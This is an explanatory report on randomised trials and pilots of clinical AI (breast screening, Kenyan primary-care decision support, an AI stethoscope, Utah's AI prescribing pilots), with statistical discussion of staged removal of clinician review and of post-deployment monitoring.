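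The radiologists often overruled the AI when it rated a scan as high risk. It flagged 490 scans as extra high risk, but they recalled only 189 of those women, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. Of the 189, 136 had cancer. The radiologists' judgement avoided many needless recalls, since recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have raised the recall rate from about 2% to 7%, although an AI working alone could have used a stricter threshold. The interim figures do not show how many of the 301 women who were not recalled had a cancer that the AI had correctly spotted.

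MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists' review reduced harm. The researchers didn't run the AI on the control group's scans either. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD came closer by comparing several ways of reading the same scans. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. Both methods were non-inferior to two radiologists. These results suggest that a radiologist adds a few percent to what the AI detects, although detection is only part of the benefit and harm of screening.

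Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence radiologists and designed the trial to use that influence, hoping that low scores would reduce false alarms and high scores would reduce missed cancers. They conclude that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false-alarm rate stayed the same. But trusting a low score too much would lead a radiologist to miss cancers, not raise false alarms. The interval cancers are better evidence on this point, but they rule out only a large overall increase.

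The results also come from one version of the software, used by mostly experienced radiologists at one reading centre. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with a newer one on past scans. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, so the newer version may not help them find more of the cancers they miss.

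### An AI that checks clinicians in Kenya

AI Consult checks clinicians' decisions, reversing the usual roles, and clinicians then decide whether to accept its corrections. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its electronic records. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, type their notes as usual. When an officer finishes a section, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews it and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an officer credits the tool with helping her detect an infant's abnormal heart sound. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, which the officer says she would otherwise have missed.

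Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' 2026 trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, who saw 9,691 enrolled patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and independent physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure.

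Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference could be due to chance.

#### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted figure favours the AI. The paper does not explain the reversal. A likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. The AI group saw 1,088 patients at the Zimmerman clinic and 90 at Pipeline, while the control group saw 401 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse in the raw figures.

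An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 29 of 1,400 (2.1%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. The adjusted analysis compares patients within the same clinic. It also allows for differences between officers, so one officer with many patients and many failures can't dominate the result.

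The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but the result changed direction after adjustment, so it depends heavily on the statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI. Their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, which makes this agreement weaker support than it appears. Assigning equal numbers of officers to each group within every clinic would probably have reduced the imbalance.

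Missing patients add some uncertainty. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. Those 90 patients are a small share of the total, but they equal nearly half the number of treatment failures. The researchers also excluded 254 patients who saw more than one officer from the same group, so the analysis was not strictly intention-to-treat.

#### How officers responded to red alerts

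Experts reviewed the AI's advice in 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts considered only 28.4% of the officers' responses justified. These figures might suggest that officers ignored most of the good advice. But partial adherence was a separate category, and it accounted for 57.3% of responses. The counts in the paper's flow chart, matched to its totals, give this breakdown:

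| Experts' view | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Advice unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Officer's response justified | 180 (92%) | 86 (15%) | 18 (8%) | 284 (28%) |

Partial adherence explains most of the low figure, accounting for 487 of the 716 responses that the experts considered unjustified. An officer might, for example, order the test the AI suggested but still prescribe an antibiotic it had advised against. The ratings don't show whether the ignored part of the advice mattered to the patient. Officers may also have had good reasons for ignoring it that they did not write down.

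The table gives a rare estimate of how well clinicians judge an AI's advice in real care. Officers completely rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but they fully followed about a fifth of each. Rejections of safe advice outnumbered rejections of unsafe advice, as the error-rate formula would predict when most advice is right. The ratio was 12 to one.

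The 40% is a rough figure because there were only 42 pieces of unsafe advice. The experts reviewed only red alerts, so the table doesn't cover mistakes that the AI failed to flag.

#### Fewer errors in an earlier study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits at Penda, found clearer benefits. Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who did not know about the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

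The results for patients were much less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 39% of patients answered. The two studies are therefore consistent, since both found better records with AI and neither found a clear improvement in patients' health.

Penda also did more to get clinicians to use the tool in the earlier study. In the first month, clinicians who could see the AI's red alerts left almost as many unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see theirs. Managers then coached the clinicians and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% with AI, compared with 40% without it. Clinicians with AI made 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month, which could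 have been chance, and 13% fewer afterwards. In the later trial, officers had no extra incentives to follow the AI.

Coaching of this kind can weaken oversight as well as strengthen it, because a clinician's score worsens whether they correctly reject a wrong alert or ignore a correct one. When clinicians left a red alert about the diagnosis unresolved, the physician raters found a diagnostic error in only 46% of cases. That figure is uncertain because the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, but a target of zero unresolved alerts would probably lead clinicians to make some bad changes.

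OpenAI funded the earlier study, took part in the analysis, and selected the physicians who rated the records. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

#### Better notes without a clear gain for patients

In the later trial, experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that officers with AI had about 70% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But the software let officers copy its suggestions into the notes, so some of the improvement may be in the wording rather than the care. The trial found no significant difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents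 the language model cost.

Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They suggest that the AI's effect might have been smaller because Penda's care was already good by local standards, officers could ignore the advice, and 14 days may be too short to see some benefits. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston adds that many primary care patients get better by themselves. For these patients, a better decision doesn't change the outcome.

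A trial could easily miss a real benefit. Suppose AI prevents 13% of treatment errors, as in the earlier study, and such errors cause half of all treatment failures. The failure rate would then fall from 2.0% to 1.87%. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 176,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if it randomised patients individually.

The evidence on harm is also imprecise. The paper calls the AI safe, and reviewers linked none of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths to it. But the researchers set no non-inferiority margin and acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The trial gives good evidence against a large increase in treatment failure, but much weaker evidence about deaths.

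### A stethoscope that most practices stopped using or used infrequently

The British trial, TRICORDER, tested a digital stethoscope that records a patient's heart sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then check the recording for signs of a common form of heart failure in which the heart pumps weakly, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease. The clinician decides which patients to examine with the stethoscope and how to act on the result. A patient with suspected heart failure still needs a blood test and a heart scan.

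Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 general practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. Staff at 96 practices received the stethoscope and training, while the other 109 practices carried on as before. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the AI group was 0.94 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The trial's other main aim was for more diagnoses to be made in the community instead of in hospital, but the AI group had no more of these than the control group.

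Clinicians made 12,725 examinations with the device, or about 13 per user over the year, so at most 1.8% of the patients registered with the AI group's practices were examined with it. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, quotes one of the investigators as saying that use fell in some practices because the device added steps to the consultation and was poorly connected to patients' records.

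Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) prepared for low use in the trial's protocol, published under the same title. They planned to consider measures such as repeat training if practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month. Over the full year, the average was about 11. But according to Pillay, in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, five practices made 34% of all recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth. The average therefore hid how little many practices used the device. The median, or the share of practices below a minimum, would have been a better warning.

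#### Why examined patients had more diagnoses

Another analysis compared patients who were examined with the stethoscope to similar patients from the control practices. The examined patients were diagnosed with heart failure at 2.33 times the rate of the control patients, atrial fibrillation at 3.45 times the rate and valve disease at 1.92 times the rate. News reports in August 2025 described these results as a success, months before the intention-to-treat result appeared in *The Lancet*.

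The comparison is no longer randomised, because clinicians chose whom to examine. They used the device on patients with symptoms such as breathlessness, who were already more likely to have heart disease. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that the result depends on how similar the researchers could make the two groups. The researchers could match patients on recorded facts such as age, but not on a doctor's unrecorded suspicion that something was wrong, and could link only about half of the examined patients to their medical records.

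A rough calculation can test whether both results could be true. The AI group's practices had 1,342 new heart failure diagnoses, or 1.9 per 1,000 patients. If examined patients had this average risk, about 24 would have received a diagnosis anyway. Multiplying that number by 2.33 would have added about 32 cases, or 2% of the total, an increase too small for the trial to detect. But if examined patients had five times the average risk, which seems plausible for people with symptoms, the device would have added about 160 cases, or 12%. The confidence interval for the whole trial extends to an increase of only 2%. The device may well help some patients, but much of the doubling is probably due to selection.

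More diagnoses would also have had a downside, since the British Heart Foundation reports that two-thirds of the patients flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it.

In an earlier American trial, the AI took less effort to use. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes this trial, in which researchers randomised 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients. The AI checked electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Clinicians with the AI diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for those without it. Pillay attributes the difference from TRICORDER to the workflow, because this AI put its result in the electrocardiogram report and automatically recommended a heart scan. That explanation is only plausible, because the two trials also differed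 in their patients and technology.

Most patients in TRICORDER never had an AI output for a clinician to accept or reject. Tests of error detection cannot measure this weakness, because clinicians decide whether to use the AI before there is any output to review.

### From better decisions to better outcomes

Process measures, such as diagnostic quality or the number of cancers found, improved in two of the trials, but the measures closest to patients' health did not clearly improve in any. MASAI's reduction in interval cancers and AI Consult's adjusted reduction in treatment failure could both be due to chance, and the stethoscope did not shift heart failure diagnoses out of hospital.

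Process measures are still worth collecting because they can reveal a problem long before enough patients have been harmed for it to show in outcomes. They are most convincing when good evidence links them to health and the AI can't improve the measure without improving care. The number of interval cancers meets the second condition better than the number of cancers found, which rises even if the extra cancers are harmless. Ratings of clinical notes are less convincing when the AI can supply the text.

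None of the three trials had an AI-alone group, so none can show whether the clinician's review made the AI safer. In breast screening, researchers could add a group in which software alone clears the scans with scores of 1–7. A third group as large as each of the other two would have required about 50,000 more women. In an AI-alone group for the stethoscope, a nurse could use it to examine every patient with suspicious symptoms, and a positive result could lead to a blood test without a doctor's decision.

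AI Consult only comments on an officer's decisions, so an AI-alone group would require a different product. Researchers could instead give all officers the tool and randomise the oversight. For example, they could randomly assign half the officers to receive coaching or to give a reason for rejecting a red alert. If those officers' patients did better, the trial would show that the change in human oversight had improved patients' health.

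## Withdrawing clinician review in stages

Utah plans to go further than these trials and gradually withdraw the clinician's review, in pilots where AI prescribes medicines. The method has three stages:

1. A clinician approves each AI decision before it takes effect.
2. The AI's decisions take effect at once, and a clinician reviews every one afterwards.
3. A clinician reviews only a sample of the decisions.

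In Liu and Liu's scheme, the software is at level A2 in the first stage and A3 in later stages. In the first stage, a clinician who catches a mistake stops it from reaching the patient. In the second, the patient may already have taken the medicine by the time a clinician catches the mistake, and in the third, no one reviews most mistakes. The plan therefore has to state in advance which results allow a move to the next stage and which events restore full review.

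### The terms of Utah's pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company for up to a year, with possible extensions, to find out whether its product is safe. Doctronic's AI began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. The office's contract with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), covers about 190 drugs and is the signed version despite its title. The AI confirms the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle and checks a prescription network for anything more recent. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and laboratory tests.

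Doctronic's AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. If the information conflicts or suggests a complication, the AI must pass the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

Nolla Health's AI, which started in October 2026, writes new prescriptions, but only for acne treatments applied to the skin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* list conditions under which it must refuse or hand over a case, including pregnancy, breastfeeding, severe acne and being under 18. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients upload photographs of their face and check in weekly, and that those who don't improve move to a clinician.

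A third company, Legion Health, has an agreement to renew psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires its AI to hand over any patient with suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or severe side effects. The three plans compare as follows:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
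| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | About 500 patients |
| Sampling after that | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | Weekly sample |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | Measured, but the contract sets no pass mark | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Accounts of Nolla's plan differ. The patient numbers and the weekly sample come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), which describes approval by one physician. According to the state's answers, two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first, and the final stage has a monthly check of at least 10%. The move out of the first stage, according to the same answers, depends on results from "hundreds of cases". The planned 100 patients could provide that many only if many of them had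 several prescriptions.

The state has tightened Doctronic's terms since the launch. Originally the AI could move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions of any kind, but now it needs 250 in each group of drugs. This is an improvement because 250 uneventful renewals of allergy tablets are very weak evidence that the AI can safely renew blood thinners, which are also on the list. The state also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

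The programs differ more in their rules for returning to an earlier stage. A severe adverse event or critical failure returns Nolla's AI to full physician review. Doctronic's contract lets the state end the pilot at any time, but doesn't set a number of errors that would return the pilot to an earlier stage.

A licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, and each company must either self-insure or buy malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The state describes this physician as accountable, but under Doctronic's contract the licensing division will not enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the physician has not dealt with the patient directly. Injured patients can still sue, and Doctronic has a malpractice policy for its AI. However, Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports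 that courts have not yet worked out who is responsible for the AI's mistakes.

### Doctronic's results and the dispute over them

Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in its first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information on the rest, which went to a second physician. At least one physician agreed with the AI in 97% of cases.

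The 97% figure makes the AI look better than it should, because a second physician who reviews only the cases where the first disagreed with the AI can only raise the agreement rate. Deciding those cases by coin toss would have raised it from 91% to 95.5%. The state's rules for Nolla require both physicians to approve, so a second physician can only lower the rate. The first physicians' 91% would be below the pass mark in both of the other pilots.

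Physicians considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state is in no hurry for that. Out of 1,000 requests, about 87 were overly cautious escalations. If the AI began approving them, they would make up about one in nine of its approvals, and the earlier results would not cover them. Michelle Mello's commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), warns that vendors may be able to change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it received at the start.

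The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic's own analyses rated every disagreement between the AI and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk or lower. The state acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board, which had learned of the pilot only after its launch, argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment and that without one, a patient might stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The state declined, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That reason depends on physicians catching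 the AI's mistakes, and none of the contract's benchmarks measures how often they do.

Doctronic's proposal contains a better answer to the board, which is that clinicians often renew long-term prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks eight sets of questions could be safer than current practice. A randomised comparison with ordinary renewals would show whether it is, but the contract does not provide for one.

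Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to the staged method itself because it makes human review episodic instead of continuous. How much this matters depends on how many dangerous errors the AI makes, which the early stages are supposed to measure.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose an AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases. If cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 cases and an error rate of 3%, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean run of 100 is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. A good approximation is:

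highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ number of cases without an error

The limit is about 0.6% after 500 clean cases and about 0.24% after 1,250, the total for the first two stages of Doctronic's original plan. The next table shows the chance that a review includes at least one serious error.

| True rate of serious errors | 100 cases | 500 cases | 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
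| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 12% |

Nolla's first 100 patients would almost certainly expose a fault that affects one patient in 20, such as choosing too strong a cream. Even 500 patients would probably not expose a fault that affects one in 1,000. Missing such a rare fault may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do lasting damage. It is harder to accept for a blood thinner, where one wrong renewal could cause a fatal bleed.

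The limit is also much weaker for errors that only a few patients could suffer. If one applicant in 50 is pregnant, 100 applicants include about two pregnant women. An AI that stopped both could still miss up to 78% of pregnancies. With 500 applicants, stopping all ten pregnant women would only lower that figure to 26%. Testers could get a better estimate by sending in a few hundred simulated applicants who mention a pregnancy in different ways.

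Some harms won't appear in a review of prescriptions. A physician who checks a 90-day renewal on the day of issue can't see a side effect that starts in week six, so somebody has to follow up with the patients. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If physicians catch only half the errors, 100 apparently clean cases are compatible with an error rate of about 6%.

Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors for similar patients would be below about 0.03%. But the company's publicised result is that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real-world cases. Clinicians may therefore have disagreed with up to 4%, and the figure does not measure how serious those disagreements were.

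### A simple stopping rule

Suppose the state will tolerate at most one serious error per 100 cases. It could require 300 clean cases in a row and restart the count after each serious error. An AI that errs in exactly 1% of cases has only a 5% chance of passing at the first attempt. With unlimited restarts, however, it is sure to pass eventually, after about 1,900 cases on average. The rule therefore needs a limit on attempts:

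1. Before the pilot, define a serious error and set the highest acceptable rate.
2. Let the AI act without prior approval only after a clean run of 3.7 ÷ that rate, or 370 cases for a limit of 1%.
3. After a serious error, find and fix the cause, then start the count again.
4. If another serious error occurs before the new count is complete, end the pilot.

An AI that errs in 1% of cases now has less than a 5% chance of passing within its two attempts, while one that errs in 0.1% of cases has about a 90% chance. Nolla's 100 patients and Doctronic's original 250 would both be too few to apply this rule at a 1% limit, and a stricter limit would need proportionately more.

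Even after the AI starts acting alone, clinicians should go back to approving every case if it makes a serious error, until someone has found the cause. Statistical monitoring charts can track less serious errors. But reviewers will find serious errors slowly if they check only a sample. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and two of them are dangerous. A 10% sample would miss both in about four months out of five, and on average reviewers wouldn't catch a dangerous renewal until the tenth one. Checking every blood thinner renewal and very few allergy tablet renewals would take no more time and probably prevent more harm.

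The number of cases reviewed in the second stage matters for the same reason. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will review a 10% sample of cases in that stage, but the contract requires a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. If each patient has one case, finding no errors in a 10% sample would leave an error rate of up to 3% plausible, while finding none in the full review would lower that limit to 0.3%.

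### Why agreement with a physician is a weak standard

Most of these pass marks measure agreement between the AI and a reviewing physician, and a dangerous AI can still score very well. Suppose 20 of 1,000 renewal requests are unsafe, and an AI approves all 1,000. The physician rejects ten of the unsafe ones and approves the rest. The AI and the physician agree in 99% of cases, which is enough to pass Legion's first stage. Yet the AI caught none of the unsafe requests, and ten of them went through.

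In this example, the physician missed half of the unsafe requests independently of the AI. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may miss more because of automation bias, and each additional miss raises the agreement rate. The American College of Physicians (2026) raised both problems in a letter to the licensing board. It argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety and asked that, before the AI renews prescriptions by itself, there be independent evidence on whether it misses clinically significant problems.

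Doctronic's physician reviewers also relied on the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI never asked about dizziness, or the patient misunderstood the question, the AI and the physician could both approve an unsafe renewal.

Some of the reviewing physicians also have ties to the company whose product they review. Doctronic's own physicians produced its five-month results, although the state has started an independent review. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians that oversees its pilot. These physicians may be conscientious, but each company benefits when its reviewers agree with its product.

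The rule against missed hard stops is better than an agreement rate because it concerns specific dangerous mistakes. A stronger test would have outside physicians decide each case before seeing the AI's answer. A clinician could also telephone a random subset of patients and take a new history, which would show what the AI had failed to ask.

### How autonomous eye screening earned its independence

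Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI that primary care clinics can use to decide whether a patient needs an eye specialist, without a specialist reading the images. Before authorisation, its developers had to show that it was accurate, and they did not measure accuracy by its agreement with a supervising doctor.

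*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) compared the AI with an independent reference standard. Staff at ten primary care sites photographed patients' eyes for the AI. Specialist graders at a separate reading centre then judged the same patients using wider photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina, which gave them better information than the AI had. They did not see the AI's results, so those results could not influence their judgments.

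Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had disease that called for a referral. The AI flagged 173 of them and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 patients. Both results passed minimum standards the researchers had set beforehand. If the AI had been judged by whether a doctor agreed with it after reviewing only its photographs and conclusions, some of the 25 missed cases might have counted as successes.

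*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant et al., 2025) evaluated a Google system after its deployment at 45 sites. Eye specialists graded images from about 4,500 patients, and the AI detected about 97% of severe cases, with a specificity of about 96%. Severe disease is easier to see than the earlier stages included in the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, so these results do not show that the Google system is better.

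In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), everyone offered an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist instead had an exam within six months. The AI's independence helped more patients get examined, but about a third of those with an abnormal AI result did not go on to see a specialist.

In prescribing, no test can settle whether the AI was right the way a better photograph can. For acne, a dermatologist could examine some of Nolla's patients in person without seeing the AI's assessment. For renewals, a panel of outside physicians could judge each case from the full medical record and a new interview, then check again after the patient had taken the medicine for three months. These checks would cost much more than asking the company's physicians whether they agree with the AI, but the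 state could run them on a few hundred patients before withdrawing those physicians' review.

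## Monitoring the AI, the clinicians and the patients after deployment

A test or staged pilot measures an AI and its reviewers with the patients, equipment and staff of one period, all of which later change. A model's behaviour can drift even if nobody modifies it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists causes including changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems and disease prevalence. The clinicians who review the output also change as they learn to trust the software and get less practice working without it.

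### What to track

Sepsis alerts are a useful example because hospitals have used them for years and some early ones failed badly. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives, so the software continuously scans patients' records and alerts a nurse or doctor when the risk looks high.

| What to track | Example for a sepsis alert | When the hospital can know |
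|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages, missing blood tests | Same day |
| AI accuracy | False alerts, and sepsis patients with no alert | Days or weeks later, once someone has reviewed the records |
| Acceptance and override | Alerts that clinicians dismiss, and what they do after accepting one | Same day |
| Review time | Time until someone responds, and time spent on the record | Same day |
| Patient outcomes | Deaths, transfers to intensive care, harm from needless antibiotics | Weeks or months later |
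| Differences between patient groups | All of the above by age, sex, ethnicity and ward | Later still, because each group is small |

The AI's inputs and the number of alerts are the quickest to check because nobody has to know the right answer. When Covid-19 reached the United States in 2020, the share of patients who triggered a widely used sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21% across 24 hospitals. Covid-19 causes many of the same signs as sepsis. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alert off that April. The FDA's research programme *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* covers detecting changes in inputs, monitoring outputs and finding the causes of a decline in performance.

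A change in inputs does not always make the AI less accurate, so the hospital has to measure accuracy too. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, describes a Covid-19 diagnostic model whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use and varied between 0.66 and 0.74, possibly by chance. The same review describes a voice system that completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatments. An overall completion rate would have hidden that failure. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* similarly warns that software can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of equipment or for one group of patients.

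Patient outcomes need separate tracking because an accurate alert doesn't help patients if nobody can act on it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) recommends linking each prediction to what later happened to the patient, but admits that this takes a lot of work.

### Why an override rate is ambiguous

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians reject the AI's output, but the count alone says little about safety. In the notation used earlier, and leaving aside cases where a clinician swaps one wrong answer for another,

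override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·h

The same rate can therefore come from very different values of the AI's error rate (*e*), the error detection rate (*c*) and the harmful override rate (*h*). In each of these three invented hospitals, clinicians override 100 of 1,000 outputs:

| | AI errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 120 | 90 | 10 | 40 |
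| Hospital B | 20 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Hospital C | 300 | 60 | 40 | 280 |

Clinician review works well at Hospital A. At Hospital B, it multiplies the number of errors by five. At Hospital C, the AI performs poorly and most of its mistakes get past review.

A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret, because it can mean better software or less checking. Review times can help distinguish the two. If clinicians used to spend a minute on each output and now spend five seconds, complacency becomes a more likely explanation, although good software would also let them work faster.

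*Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found 18 that gave details of how clinics used the software. Only four of those reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, and the rates ranged from 12% to 38%. These rates don't show which of the four had the best oversight.

Reviewing cases where clinicians and the AI disagree is more informative. In Pulse+IT, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia calls a feedback loop built on clinicians' overrides one of the most valuable safeguards in its AI triage service. A British hospital trust studied cases where clinicians and a fracture-detection AI disagreed, and put the lessons into a checklist for other hospitals, according to *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*.

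But a review of disagreements misses every error that the clinician accepted, so the hospital also needs to check a random sample of accepted outputs. Out of 100 accepted outputs, this check would find about three errors at Hospital A, one at Hospital B and 27 at Hospital C. Hospital B has the fewest, but an audit of its overrides would find that 90% of them are harmful. A hospital can also measure the detection rate directly by planting errors.

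*Beyond Time Saved* suggests having clinicians who use AI scribes write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI's. This can reveal omissions they would not notice from the draft alone, such as a patient's own explanation of an illness.

### The cumulative sum chart

A hospital that counts errors each week has to decide whether an increase is due to more than chance. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over the expected count, so that a modest but lasting change eventually triggers an alarm. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection.

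Suppose a nurse checks 100 randomly chosen sepsis alerts every week. When the system is working normally, about 50 of them are false, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of five. The hospital wants to know if the number rises to 55. It calculates:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of false alerts in week *t*, and *k* is a reference value halfway between the normal and the worrying level, in this case 52.5. The sum *S* starts at zero and never falls below it, so a run of good weeks can't build up credit that would hide a later problem. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a threshold, *h*, which the hospital has set at 20. (This *h* is unrelated to the harmful override rate.)

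In the following series, the alerts get worse from week 4:

| Week | False alerts | Minus 52.5 | Sum (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 54 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 49 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 57 | +4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 53 | +0.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 58 | +5.5 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 51 | −1.5 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 59 | +6.5 | 15.5 |
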